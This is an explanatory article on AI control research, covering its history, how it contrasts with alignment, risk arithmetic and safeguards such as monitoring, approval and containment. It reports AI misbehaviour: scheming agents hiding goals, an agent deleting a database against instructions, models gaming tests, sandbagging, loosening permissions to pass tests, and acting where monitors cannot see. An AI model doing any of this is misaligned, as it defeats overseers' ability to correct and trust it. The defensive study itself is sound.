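# AI control as a research field, and whether its safeguards will be ready in time

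## What is AI control, and where did it come from?

AI control is the branch of AI safety research on how to use an AI system safely even if its goals are bad. Its researchers care most about internal deployment, which is an AI company's use of its own AI systems for its own work, often before public release. The company might have thousands of AI agents running around the clock on its servers, writing code, launching experiments and reading the results. An agent is an AI system that takes actions, such as running code, as well as answering questions.

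An agent in this position may be misaligned, meaning that it has goals or habits that conflict with what the developers intended. Even a bad habit can do damage. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University cites an agent that deleted a software company's live database despite explicit instructions not to proceed without human approval. Scheming is harder to deal with because the agent hides its unwanted goals from the people in charge while pursuing them. CSET warns that a scheming agent inside an AI company could use the company's computing power for unauthorised experiments, or covertly influence the training of later models so that they share its goals.

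The natural response is to use a monitor, which is a person, program or AI model that checks what an agent does and flags suspicious actions. Employees can read every code change proposed by a handful of agents, but with thousands of agents, other AI models have to do much of the reading. The company then has to decide how far to trust those models, and much of control research starts from that problem.

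AI alignment is research that tries to make an AI system want what its developers or users intend. AI control is research on safeguards that should prevent serious harm even if the AI system is misaligned and works against them. Redwood Research, the nonprofit that founded the field, compares control to ordinary company security in *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. A firm that takes security seriously limits the harm a few disloyal employees can do, because establishing that every employee is loyal is too hard. CSET compares testing a model before use to a background check on a new hire, which is worth doing but doesn't replace safeguards such as locks.

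The threshold for "serious" harm has shifted over the years. In April 2024, *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt* (Filan, 2024), a podcast interview with two Redwood researchers, described the goal as making sure that AI systems could not take over the world even if they tried. CSET later described it in more everyday terms, as getting useful work out of agents even when they intentionally misbehave. *ControlConf 2026* (2026) tests any safety technique with one question: would it still work if the model were actively trying to subvert it? It uses "control" for both this way of assessing risk and the techniques that might pass the assessment, so a claim that a company "does control" could mean either or both.

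### An old name with a new meaning

The term "control" was used in discussions of AI before the field existed. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom wrote of "the control problem", meaning the whole challenge of dealing with a machine whose preferences might differ from its operator's. He included any solution, from giving the machine better motives to confining it to a sealed computer.

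Paul Christiano, whose ideas shaped much of later alignment research, took up the phrase and named his blog after it. He described the blog's contents as speculations on the design of safe, efficient AI systems (*Paul Christiano's AI control blog*, 2016). In November 2016, his post *AI “safety” vs “control” vs “alignment”* compared the rival terms. He used "control" to mean making sure that AI systems don't competently pursue the wrong thing, which is roughly what people now call alignment. He kept "alignment" for the more demanding goal of building systems that share human values.

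Some colleagues disliked the name "the control problem", and in 2017, after an email discussion with researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Christiano adopted "alignment" instead. By April 2018 he was defining an aligned AI as one that tries to do what its operator wants, and at some point in those years his blog became *AI Alignment*. He noted that alignment was narrower than Bostrom's control problem, which also covered confining an AI to a sealed computer. Alignment meant avoiding the clash of preferences in the first place, and Christiano saw a tentative consensus in favour of that approach.

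So the sealed computer and similar precautions were left without a fashionable name. Redwood supplied one in December 2023 with the paper *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*. On its web page *AI Control*, Redwood describes the paper as a study of techniques in which weaker, trusted models oversee stronger, untrusted ones. The International Conference on Machine Learning, one of the main venues in the subject, later selected it for an oral presentation. CSET credits Redwood with coining the term that month, but the phrase was already in use and Redwood gave it its current meaning.

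When Redwood defined control, it also argued that researchers worried about scheming had mostly either worked on alignment or conflated it with control, and that this confusion had left control with too little attention. Separating the two makes it clear that a scheming model can cause a catastrophe only if its developers have failed at both.

Older senses of "control" are still in use. Stuart Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, whose subtitle includes "the problem of control", is about alignment. Engineers use "control" to mean regulating a running system, usually through feedback, as a thermostat does. In texts on AI risk from before about 2018, "AI control" probably means "alignment".

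### From one paper to a field

The large companies at first published nothing under the heading of control. Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, collected 80 papers on safe AI development that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published from January 2022 to July 2024, and found none about control. Thirty-one of the papers were about making better use of human feedback in training, and another 19 were about mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out a model's reasoning from its internal workings.

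The count of zero is not as bad as it sounds, because Redwood's paper appeared in the 24th of the 31 months covered. The category barely existed for most of the period, and Delaney and colleagues knew of no other paper, from any organization, that was presented as control. They assigned each paper to a single category, although some earlier work on helping people evaluate a model's output is technically similar to control. They also could not count research that the companies kept private. The count does show that control began outside the companies that would have to use it. Delaney and colleagues expected those companies to take more interest if outsiders could show that the approach was promising.

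According to CSET, by the second half of 2025 Google DeepMind had described control as a second "line of defense" in a long paper on its technical approach to safety, and Anthropic had included control in the work of a new research team. OpenAI had signalled less interest. But researchers at all three companies had published on a closely related topic, monitoring a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it acts or answers.

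The field also gained its own conference, ControlConf, first held in London on 27 and 28 March 2025 by Redwood, the nonprofit FAR.AI and the British government's AI Security Institute. The organisers noted in *London ControlConf 2025* (2025) that many people were new to the field or had yet to engage with it directly, and they wanted to discuss, among other questions, how ambitious control strategies should be. Speakers came from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, government and nonprofits. Redwood had drawn a comparison with disloyal employees, and one speaker, the former FBI special agent Steve Kelly, came from the field that deals with them. He explained how national security organisations handle insider threats through vetting before employment, continuous monitoring and plans for responding to incidents (FAR.AI staff, 2025).

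It is harder to tell whether official documents from 2025 show growth, because "control" has several meanings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) came out of an international meeting of AI safety researchers that April, and CSET lists it among the signs that control was catching on. Its chapter on control, however, starts from the engineer's definition and includes off-switches, watermarks for AI-generated images, the tracking of computer chips and society's resilience to disruption. The chapter names "AI control" in Redwood's sense in one bullet point, in quotation marks, under a heading about using AI systems that are not agents as guardrails.

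The American reference is even shorter. The White House's AI Action Plan, published on 23 July 2025 (House Science Committee, 2026), recommended a technology programme, led by the Pentagon's Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency, to advance "AI interpretability, AI control systems, and adversarial robustness". CSET's explainer on control treats this as an endorsement of the idea. It may be, but "control systems" is also a common engineering phrase, and three words in a list are weak evidence. CSET's *Trump's Plan for AI* also points out that the plan's key measures are only proposals.

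The second ControlConf, held in Berkeley on 18 and 19 April 2026 (*Berkeley ControlConf 2026*, 2026), is better evidence. It drew 200 researchers, engineers and policy professionals. The organisers recalled that a year earlier control had been mostly a research conversation, consisting of scattered papers, a few blog posts, and dedicated teams at the AI Security Institute and Anthropic. At the 2026 conference, staff from OpenAI and Anthropic discussed safeguards already in use inside their companies, and outside evaluators discussed how to test them. The organisers are not neutral judges of their own field's progress, and one of CSET's authors was on a Redwood research team. The conference was also small for a subject whose big conferences draw thousands. Still, the presence of people who run such safeguards for a living is a qualitative change from 2024.

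International research priorities also moved a little closer to Redwood's sense of control. Casper and Mindermann (2026) kept the engineer's definition in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, but they said the most pressing needs include methods for both control and alignment that hold up against AI systems working to undermine them.

### Why interest came late

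People who worried about AI takeover had considered the basic idea of AI control before 2023. Many had rejected it, for reasons that made sense given the kind of AI they had in mind.

Those machines were far more capable than any human. Taylor and colleagues (2016), setting out problems for alignment research, asked for solutions that would still apply to systems much more capable than those of the day. They wrote that a solution that relies on the system not thinking of some strategy, or not knowing a fact it could discover, "should be considered unsatisfactory in the long term". Christiano set the same standard in Arbital's *Scalable AI control*, which uses "control" in its older sense: "We should not be satisfied with control techniques that will eventually break down". He wanted methods that would keep working, and preferably work better, as AI improved. Monitoring an AI or restricting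 its access doesn't meet that standard, because a system that can get past such safeguards will eventually be built.

There was also some weariness with newcomers. Redwood acknowledges that machine learning researchers often propose control as grounds for optimism when they first hear the case for worrying about AI takeover. They usually haven't considered how powerful AI systems would be in aggregate, or that scheming systems might evade detection, cooperate with one another and attack the safeguards. Redwood agrees that proposals which ignore these problems fail.

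Redwood concedes that control won't work on arbitrarily powerful AI. It focuses instead on the first systems able to reduce the risk from later ones, for instance by greatly speeding up safety research. These systems would be dangerous without safeguards, but people and weaker, better understood models might still be able to constrain them. Control only has to stop a scheming system from causing a catastrophe before someone catches it. After that, Redwood argues, everyone can see that there is a serious problem, and it becomes much easier to make the case for shutting the system down until a credible solution exists.

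On this reading, the 2016 position and Redwood's hardly contradict each other, because Taylor and colleagues were writing about the long term, and Redwood doesn't rely on control to work that far ahead. The disagreement is over whether the period before then will last long enough, and be useful enough, to be worth protecting. Control could matter a great deal if companies use that period to get alignment research out of systems they don't fully trust, but the extra time will be wasted if they spend it racing ahead. Arguments about control techniques can't settle which of these the companies will do.

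It also helped that AI was getting closer to the stage at which control would be needed. Redwood's founding essay uses GPT-4 as an example of a model not capable enough to be plausibly scheming, so the field began by designing safeguards against something that did not yet exist. Even in April 2026, the keynote speakers in Berkeley nearly agreed that most of the risk still lay ahead. The invitation to that meeting, *Announcing ControlConf 2026*, was more urgent. It said that agents had improved so much since the previous conference that the safety of real deployments was close to depending on control techniques.

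By July, Casper and Mindermann were describing AI developers that used their internal models across the whole organisation, including to build new models and automate safety checks. They asked researchers to work out how plausible and how near an intelligence explosion might be, a period of very fast AI progress in which AI systems improve AI and each improvement speeds up the next. Redwood designed control for a stage that ends when AI becomes too capable to constrain. An intelligence explosion would end that stage sooner, possibly before anyone had made the safeguards reliable.

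## How does control differ from alignment as a research programme?

According to CSET, alignment is meant to prevent a model from attempting harm, while control is meant to make such attempts fail. Alignment researchers therefore work mostly on the model itself, through its training. Control researchers can take the model as it is and work on what it is allowed to access, which monitors check its output, and when a person has to approve an action.

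Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, planned Google DeepMind's work on misalignment along these lines. For alignment, they want to help people judge work they couldn't judge unaided, train the model on those judgements, and search for situations where it still behaves badly. They expect these methods to leave some gaps. For control, they borrow measures from computer security, such as restricting the model's access and logging what it does.

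| | Alignment | Control |
|---|---|---|
| What researchers assume about the model | Training can shape its goals | Its goals may be bad, and it may be working against its operators |
| What they try to change | The model, mainly through training | The model's permissions, the monitoring and the human review around it |
| What counts as success | The model doesn't attempt serious harm | No attempt gets as far as serious harm |
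| What evidence they need | Signs that it would behave well even if it could get away with behaving badly | Signs that it can't get past the safeguards even with expert help |
| How the work fails | The model behaves well in tests and badly later | The model is more capable than the tests suggested, or acts where there are no safeguards |

A company that had really aligned a model could relax, but a controlled model is safe only while someone keeps the safeguards running. Redwood Research therefore objects when researchers call a whole arrangement "aligned" because it is safe and useful. People who hear that word may drop the vigilance that made the arrangement safe.

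Redwood wants companies to have both control and alignment. It can imagine emergencies in which a company must rely on only one, for example by using control to run a model it knows is badly misaligned. But it advises companies to keep control in place for every model that might be capable of scheming, including models that only employees use, until they have "an extremely solid argument for alignment", which nobody yet knows how to produce.

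### Turning motives into capabilities

According to *ControlConf 2026*, control's main value is that it turns safety into a question about capabilities. Researchers ask whether a model could sabotage their research with the safeguards in place, rather than whether it wants to.

Motives are hard to test because a model that behaves well may have good intentions or may have worked out that someone is testing it. The most direct test is out of the question because, as *Giving AIs safe motivations* explains, it would mean giving an AI a real chance to escape human control and relying on it to refuse. Researchers can offer fake chances instead, but a capable schemer might recognise them.

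In April 2025, Shah and colleagues wrote that no reliable method existed for measuring how misaligned a model is. This was still a problem when Shah and Farquhar (2026) reported, in *A Summary of Recent Work (July 2026)*, that projects to evaluate alignment are usually either important or tractable, but not both. Google DeepMind's safety team has built tests from real uses of its models, so that the models are less likely to notice they are being tested. Shah and Farquhar guess that these tests might catch early schemers but probably not very competent ones. They also found that a model may behave worse when it recognises a test, in the case they describe because it thought the test was about strategic skill. Recognising a test can therefore make a model seem either more or less aligned than it is.

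A control evaluation avoids much of this. The company first decides which of its models might be scheming, and Redwood Research would by default include every model capable enough to do it. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, then looks for ways such a model could cause an unacceptable outcome, trains the model to carry them out, and estimates how often it would succeed. Nobody has to know the model's goals, because the red team supplies harmful ones. The team also has advantages the model lacks. It knows the safeguards, has plenty of time to think, and can try again after failing, whereas a real schemer might not get a second chance. If the team can't find a way past the safeguards, the model on its own probably can't either.

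Two experiments described by Shah and colleagues suggest that hidden abilities are easier to find than hidden motives. In the first, researchers trained a model to hide an ability unless its instructions contained a password, then tried to recover the ability without the password. Training the model on an expert's demonstrations often worked, and sometimes also restored abilities that the demonstrations didn't cover. In the second, a team gave a model a secret objective, trained it not to reveal the objective, and challenged other teams to find it. Several did, but they relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without those samples failed. In both experiments the researchers planted what the testers were looking for, so neither shows how a goal or ability that arose naturally would behave.

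Control's main attraction is that people can test it, but even if this is easier than testing alignment, it is still hard. Redwood Research warns that if a control evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real figure is probably more like 5% to 20%, because the evaluation itself may be flawed.

*Should we control AI instead of aligning it?*, a blog post that argues we should not, explains where such errors might come from. A red team can't easily tell whether it has thought of every strategy or drawn out the model's best performance, especially on a task as hard to score as sabotaging research. If the red team underestimates the model, the company may have gained very little safety without knowing it. The post still favours monitors as an extra layer, since they are cheap and have "basically no downside".

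A misaligned model might deliberately do badly in a capability test so that its developers think it harmless. The password experiment is encouraging on this point, but it shows that control researchers can't ignore motives altogether.

### The arithmetic of two defences

The two programmes work on different parts of the same product:

risk = P(harmful attempt) × P(success given an attempt)

Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model attempts something seriously harmful while a company is using it, and a 10% chance that an attempt succeeds despite the safeguards. The risk of serious harm is then 0.20 × 0.10 = 0.02, or 2%. Alignment lowers the first number and control lowers the second. Halving either one reduces the risk to 1%.

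So the formula gives no reason to prefer one programme to the other. The choice depends on which number is easier to reduce, and people who have thought about it disagree widely. The alignment researcher Mark Xu, in *Alignment researchers should think hard about switching to working on AI Control*, guessed that a roughly even split would be best among the post's readers, partly because control can draw on what organisations already know about insider threats. *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* (2026) estimates that 5–6% of technical safety researchers work on control and 20–25% on alignment. Its recommendation, also a guess, is about eight to one in favour of alignment, mainly because control may stop working at a lower level of AI capability.

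Applying the formula to averages can give the wrong risk. Suppose a company's models fall into two equal groups. In the less capable half, the chance of an attempt is 10% and the chance that an attempt succeeds is 2%, so the risk is 0.2%. In the more capable half, the figures are 30% and 18%, so the risk is 5.4%. The averages are the same as before, 20% and 10%, and multiplying them gives 2%. But the true average risk is 2.8%, halfway between 0.2% and 5.4%.

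The risk is higher because three quarters of the attempts come from the models that are more likely to succeed. The success rate across all attempts is 14%, so the risk is 20% × 14% = 2.8%. Averages can also make a safety effort look better than it is. If researchers aligned the weaker half so well that it never attempted harm, the average chance of an attempt would fall from 20% to 15%, but the risk would only fall from 2.8% to 2.7%.

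These numbers are made up, but there is some reason to expect the pattern. CSET says Redwood's safeguards are based on the assumption that more advanced agents may be more likely to form unwanted goals and less likely to show signs of them before a company deploys them. They would presumably also be better at getting past safeguards. To know its risk, a company would have to estimate both numbers for each model and each use, and worry most about the strongest models.

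A similar problem arises when a company combines several defences that may fail together. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, compare one technique that has a 1% chance of failing with ten techniques that each have a 10% chance. If the ten fail independently, the chance that they all fail is one in ten billion. If they always fail together, it is 10%, ten times the risk of using the single technique. Dung and Mai examined seven alignment techniques and tentatively concluded that many of them fail under the same conditions.

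That is an argument for adding control, which doesn't depend on training having worked. But control isn't fully independent of alignment. Two of the conditions Dung and Mai list, a company's unwillingness to pay for safety and a sudden jump in AI capabilities, would weaken control too.

### Work that serves both

A readable chain of thought is useful to both programmes. A monitor can read it to catch an agent planning something harmful, and alignment researchers can read it to find out why a model misbehaved. However, the two programmes can conflict over how to use it. If developers penalise a model in training whenever a monitor objects to its reasoning, the model may learn to hide the bad behaviour and carry on with it. Shah and colleagues therefore suggest that developers may want to run monitors during training without using them as a training signal, which gives up a possible alignment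 tool to keep monitoring useful for control.

Both programmes also use interpretability, but they hold it to different standards. Shah and colleagues hope it will help monitors and one day expose models that only appear to be aligned. Redwood Research won't count it as evidence of safety in a control evaluation, because whether it works on a scheming model depends on how that model represents its plans internally, which nobody knows in advance. Its evaluations count only what the model is unable to do. A company can still use interpretability as an extra check, but on this view that check doesn't justify calling a model controlled.

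Two kinds of sabotage test are easy to confuse. In recent system cards, the technical reports that companies publish with new models, Anthropic and Meta have included tests that give an agent a main task and a hidden side task. According to *ControlConf 2026*, these measure whether the agent can complete the side task without a monitor flagging it. Shah and Farquhar report that Google DeepMind's Gram system instead tests how inclined a model is to commit sabotage. Good results on the system card tests are evidence about control, while good results from Gram are evidence about alignment.

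Google DeepMind's safety team divides its work into seven areas, and only one, Agent Control & Monitorability, has "control" in its name. It tries to keep chains of thought readable and works with Google's security teams to build monitors for the agents the company uses internally. Deep Alignment works on training current Gemini models. The safety team used to avoid such work because it considered it a poor guide to future risks, but now thinks today's models are probably similar enough to the ones that will substantially speed up AI research. Amplified Oversight looks for ways weak overseers can train strong models well, mostly by having AI systems debate each other. Causal Alignment studies what experiments can reveal about an agent's goals and beliefs.

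The other three areas don't fit neatly into either control or alignment. Interpretability researchers audit models for misalignment and help improve monitoring. Alignment Evaluations builds the tests of models' motives. Frontier Safety assesses severe risks from Google's models and helps decide how the company should respond.

If chains of thought stop being readable, Shah and Farquhar expect to rely on control next. They use "control" more narrowly than usual, since the term normally covers safeguards against a misaligned model, including monitors that read chains of thought. Google DeepMind has planned for unreadable chains of thought in its AI Control Roadmap. Axios' *Google DeepMind prepares for rogue AI agents* (2026) describes the roadmap as treating agents "less like software tools and more like potential insider threats".

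The most ambitious way to combine the programmes is to have AI systems do alignment research while under control. *Should we control AI instead of aligning it?* sketches a possible process in which a controlled system finds better control techniques, developers use these to build a system they can trust more, and that system makes further progress on alignment. The post expresses doubt that anyone could be confident enough in the control to make this work.

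In the replies to Xu, the commentator Wei Dai argued that parts of alignment are philosophically confusing and hard to check, and that a misaligned AI probably wouldn't be much use on those parts because people couldn't trust its answers. Redwood's Ryan Greenblatt answered that a lot of useful alignment work doesn't have this problem, and that people might need to check only a small share of what the AI produces. He added that extra time with very powerful AI systems would help people study them, even if the systems did none of the research. If Dai is right, control can still give people more time, but they will have to do the hardest part of the research themselves.

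### Is there really a line?

Alignment and control share so much work that they may not be separate things. Alignment comes in degrees. If it means that an AI does what people want, then people surely also want to be safe from its remaining faults, and control begins to look like alignment to a lower standard. The field's vocabulary also blurs the distinction. Dung and Mai classify monitoring as "backward alignment", a term for measures that limit harm from imperfectly aligned systems. Shah and colleagues list control as one of four kinds of "alignment safety case", where a safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use.

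Some of the disagreement is only about definitions. When Redwood Research contrasts control with alignment, it uses "alignment" to mean making sure that models aren't scheming, which is much closer to a yes-or-no question than whether they do what people want. Xu uses the broader meaning and accepts that "everything is in degrees", but still finds the distinction useful. Xu cares about how aligned an AI is compared with how aligned it has to be for a particular job. Alignment research raises the actual level of alignment, and control research lowers the level required.

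A better reply to the objection is that alignment and control need different evidence, even when they use the same technique. In the discussion below *I think alignment work is more promising than control work*, commenters call the two "lenses" for looking at a technique. For example, developers might have a monitor read the code an agent writes. If they use its warnings to train the agent, they need to know whether the agent will still behave well without the monitor. If they use the monitor to block dangerous code, they need to know how much dangerous code gets past it. Good results on one question are weak evidence about the other.

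The four safety cases divide in the same way. One is the case that the model couldn't cause severe harm even if it tried, and another is that people would notice a harmful output and stop it in time. Both depend on what the model can do. The other two depend on what its training encouraged it to want, or on an understanding of its internal workings. A model can become somewhat better aligned without changing the evidence needed for the first two.

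This reply works best when the monitors are weak. Shah and colleagues point out that an argument from control has to allow for AI monitors that are also misaligned and choose not to report what they see. Redwood's answer is to use monitors that aren't capable enough to scheme, so that capability tests are enough for them too. But if the agents become much more capable than their monitors, the company will want stronger monitors and will then need evidence about their motives. The two programmes are therefore likely to become less distinct as AI improves.

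### Models that only want a good score

Control researchers designed their evaluations with schemers in mind, yet *ControlConf 2026* notes that scheming doesn't cause most of today's misbehaviour. More often, a model writes code that passes the tests without solving the problem, or plays down the flaws in its work. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* (2026) groups such cases under "fitness-seeking", a family of motives centred on doing well in training and evaluations. The best-known of these motives is wanting a high reward for the current task. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that this motive is plausible because it is simple and takes no unnecessary reasoning to act on, and that the same is true of related motives, such as wanting to be the model that the company chooses to deploy.

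A fitness-seeker is usually less dangerous than a schemer. Developers can often give it what it seeks without giving up much, and it tends to misbehave early enough for them to notice. Copies of the model also have less incentive to work together, because each pursues its own score.

Control also helps, with little change, against models that seek only a high score, because a safeguard that stops a determined saboteur should stop them as well. It can be useful against harms far short of catastrophe. One commenter on *I think alignment work is more promising than control work* imagines safeguards that reduce a model's cheating from 10% of difficult cases to 2%. Some safeguards may work better against these models than against schemers. If one copy of a model monitors another, a copy that seeks only its own reward has no obvious reason to cover up for the other, though Redwood Research doesn't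 expect this to come close to removing the risk.

Control does little about sloppy work, which Redwood regards as perhaps the biggest drawback of fitness-seeking, where a model works only for the score. Such a model will do well at whatever its overseers can check. Much research on making AI more capable is easy to check, because an experiment shows whether performance went up. Safety research is often harder to check, so poor work could pass for good and give a company false confidence in its plans. A monitor looking for sabotage might not flag this work, because it isn't sabotage. The formula for risk also omits this danger.

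Rewarding better work in training is a more direct remedy, and it is part of alignment. The essay allots roughly 30% of the effort on fitness-seeking to alignment and 15% to control. The rest goes to other measures, such as finding out which motives are safer and giving models what they want in return for cooperation.

Fitness-seeking motives may also change while a model is in use. One copy might pick up a more ambitious goal during a difficult task and pass it on to others through shared notes or memory. Testing the model's motives before deployment wouldn't reveal this, so Redwood recommends continuing to audit models throughout their use. It also proposes a less pessimistic kind of control evaluation, in which the red team directs only a small share of the model's actions and tries to cause a failure elsewhere. This would let a company justify safeguards that look inadequate when every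 copy is assumed hostile from the start. However, the result depends on an assumption about the model's motives, which control evaluations were designed to avoid, and the company will overestimate its safety if the model is a patient schemer.

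## Which techniques does control cover?

Most of the safeguards that control researchers study are older than AI agents. Banks and software companies already limit what their employees can open, record what they do and ask for a second signature on dangerous actions. According to *How to evaluate control measures for AI agents?*, a summary from the UK government's AI Security Institute, AI developers already practise a basic form of control when they require human approval or use red teams.

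Control assumes that the agent may be working against the safeguards, but much practical advice on agents doesn't. Casper and Mindermann's companion report on agents, which collects practices from companies and regulators, covers agents that malfunction or that people hijack or misuse, but not agents that pursue misaligned goals. UK AISI warns that safeguards against misuse aren't designed to resist a misaligned model.

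| Safeguard | Purpose | What must be true for it to work | Main cost | Older practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on access and permissions | Keep harmful actions out of the agent's reach | The limits cover every route to the sensitive system, and the agent can't change them | Slower work and time spent granting exceptions | Giving employees keys only to the rooms they need |
| Logging | Preserve a record of what happened | The record is complete, and the agent can't alter it | Storage and protection of confidential data | Audit trails in accounting |
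| Monitoring | Find suspicious actions among many ordinary ones | The monitor sees the activity, recognises the danger and reports it | Computing power and false alarms | Fraud detection on bank cards |
| Approval before high-risk actions | Stop serious harm before it happens | The company knows which actions are high-risk, and the approver understands the request | Delay | Two signatures on a large payment |
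| Human review | Work out what a suspicious action meant | Reviewers have enough skill, time and information | Skilled staff | Internal investigations |
| Containment plans | Limit the damage from an agent caught misbehaving | People can stop the agent without its cooperation, and are willing to do so | Lost work and regular practice | Fire drills |

### Limits and logs

"Least privilege" is the security rule that people and programs should have only the access their work requires. Suppose an engineer asks an agent to speed up the code that feeds data into training runs. The agent starts in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, where it can edit and test its own copy of the code but can't change the version everyone else uses. CSET uses a very similar arrangement to illustrate the rule.

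Casper and Mindermann recommend that an agent's permissions follow its current task, because an agent may do twenty unrelated jobs in a day, whereas an employee's permissions might stay the same for a year. They also recommend that any extension require new authorisation. The sandbox also has to restrict the files the agent can change and the network connections it can open, because a gap in either restriction weakens the other.

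Capping the amount of data that can leave a data centre would make it harder for a leading model to copy itself elsewhere, because the model takes up so much storage. CSET also suggests caps on how long an agent's code can run and how much computing power it can use. Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, points out that decision-makers can restrict a system's deployment and permissions immediately, even while they are unsure what it can do or is inclined to do.

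Restricting an agent's access makes it less convenient to use. An agent without internet access can't look up the manual for unfamiliar software, and the engineer has to decide whether to make an exception. Huawei Cloud seems to expect some carelessness. In advice that Casper and Mindermann quote, it warns users of one popular agent "not to grant permissions with a single click to save time".

While the agent works, the system logs the engineer's request, the files the agent opens, the commands it runs and their results, and its chain of thought. Each entry has to identify the agent and the person it was working for. This is harder than with employees because an agent may create helper agents that exist for only a few minutes. The log should be stored where the agent can't edit it, in a form that shows any later changes. It may also contain confidential data, so the company has to keep it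 secure.

Logging prevents nothing by itself. If the agent puts a flaw in the data code, the log records it, but the work continues until someone reads the log.

### Why AI models do the monitoring

CSET argues that security practices built around human work could burden a company that runs thousands of agents. If 2,000 agents each proposed ten code changes a day, checking them all at ten minutes per change would take more than 400 full-time reviewers. The company could slow the agents to a pace that people can follow, but it would lose much of the benefit of using them.

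Ordinary cybersecurity also has trouble judging whether an agent's changes are harmful, because much of it is designed to keep intruders out, and the agent is already inside with a legitimate reason to edit the code. A firewall can block a connection to an unknown server, but it can't detect whether a change to the data code will quietly damage the training data. That takes a reviewer who understands code, and only AI models can read as fast as the agents write. CSET compares having AI models review agents' work to companies requiring one employee to sign off on another's sensitive actions.

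In the example, the monitor reads the proposed change alongside the engineer's request. Most of the change does what the engineer asked, but the agent has also edited a file that controls who can read the training data, which has no obvious connection with speed. The monitor gives the change a high suspicion score and flags it for a person to review.

The company has to choose how high a score should trigger a flag. Suppose that 2 of the day's 20,000 changes are harmful, and that the monitor flags 90% of harmful changes and 1% of harmless ones. It will flag about 202 changes a day, and on average only 1.8 of them will be harmful. People now have to read only about 1% of the changes, but more than 99% of the flags are false alarms. The monitor will still miss one harmful change every five days on average. If the company lowers the threshold, the monitor will catch more harmful changes and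 raise more false alarms.

Reading an agent's chain of thought can reveal harmful plans, and it may also clear up a misunderstanding, for instance if the agent wrote that a test had failed because it couldn't read a file. But reasoning that looks innocent is only weak evidence that the agent is innocent. Casper and Mindermann note that models have given a logical argument for an answer they had taken from a hint. Future models may also not reason in readable text, which is another reason to monitor actions too.

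A monitor that checks each action before it takes effect can prevent harm, but it delays all the agent's work. If the monitor reads the log afterwards, it causes no delay but can only help limit the damage. In the sandbox, checking afterwards will often be enough, because the agent's edits don't affect anyone else until the company adopts them.

Even an accurate monitor can't catch harmful behaviour in activity it doesn't see. A safeguard's coverage is the share of a company's AI activity to which it applies. If the monitor in the example covers only 60% of the agents' work, and harmful changes are equally common everywhere, it will catch 0.9 × 0.6 = 54% of them. The figure could be lower for a scheming agent, which has a reason to act where it isn't monitored. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) call for independent evaluators inside AI companies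 to check whether monitors cover the agent activity that matters, flag harmful behaviour reliably and pass their flags to people who review them properly.

### When people step in

The agent now asks to merge its change, adding it to the version of the code that everyone uses. After the merge, a mistake that would have affected one copy could affect every training run. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) assumes that a person normally reviews an agent's code before a merge, and usually has to approve any command that isn't on a permitted list. These assumptions are based partly on public documents from AI companies, and the paper notes that not every developer has all these safeguards.

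A person can't approve every action, so the company has to choose which ones need approval. A Singapore government framework that Casper and Mindermann summarise lists four grounds for requiring it: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits set by the user. Running a test in the sandbox would normally involve none of these. Changing who can read the training data is high-stakes and unusual for this task. For the riskiest actions, Stanford Law School's *From Logging to Transparency* lists "dual control", which requires two people to agree.

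Too many approval requests make approval less useful. Anthropic and Perplexity have both warned of approval fatigue, in which people get used to the requests and stop reading them. According to Casper and Mindermann, Anthropic found that experienced users let agents proceed automatically more often but also interrupted them more often. These users may have switched from approving individual actions to supervising agents more generally. That could be sensible, but how often they interrupted doesn't show whether they stopped the actions that mattered.

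Human review takes longer than approval because the reviewer has to find out what the agent was doing before deciding whether to allow it. In the example, the reviewer sees from the log that a test failed because the agent couldn't read a file, and that the agent then loosened the permissions to make the test pass. This is a bad habit, but the reviewer finds no sign of scheming. The reviewer removes the edit, approves the rest of the change and tells the people who train the model.

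Reviewers should also read a random sample of changes that the monitor didn't flag, or the company may never learn what the monitor misses. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends giving reviewers tools to search, group and summarise logs, and then testing the reviewers. They would explain what happened in completed work, why, and where someone could have intervened, and the company would measure their accuracy and speed. Such tests would fill a gap in the research. UK AISI's *Our Research Agenda* notes that earlier control studies used language models in place of human reviewers, and calls for research on real ones.

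If the reviewer had instead found evidence that the agent loosened the permissions to steal data, the company would need its containment plan. This plan is written in advance and covers how to restrict or shut down an AI system caught working against its operators. Staff would stop the agent, cancel its passwords and keys, preserve the logs and undo its changes. They would also have to investigate other copies of the model, because they came from the same training and may have the same goals.

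The plan should name the person who can order a wider shutdown and the evidence that person needs. By the time of an incident, the company may depend on the model for much of its work, and its managers will have strong reasons to prefer an innocent explanation.

A full shutdown isn't always necessary. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" that starts with slowing the agent's use of tools, then cuts it off from sensitive resources, and ends with permanent shutdown. The stopping mechanism has to work from outside the agent so the agent can't interfere with it. Companies also need ways to reverse what an agent has already done. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Internal Monitoring and Control Interventions* (2025), one company says it can return a deployed model to an earlier version worldwide within 12 hours. That may be quick enough for a faulty product, but a company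 needs a much faster way to stop agents that work on its own systems. In 12 hours, the 2,000 agents in the example would propose 10,000 code changes.

### Testing the safeguards

Even a company with all six kinds of safeguard needs a control evaluation to find out whether they would stop a scheming model. The results can then serve as evidence in a safety case.

To evaluate the safeguards on the code agent, the company would build a realistic copy of its coding system. The red team's stand-in model would attempt harmful changes while doing useful work, and a blue team would run the safeguards. The evaluators would also measure how much useful work the agent completed, because safeguards that block everything prevent harm but make the agent useless.

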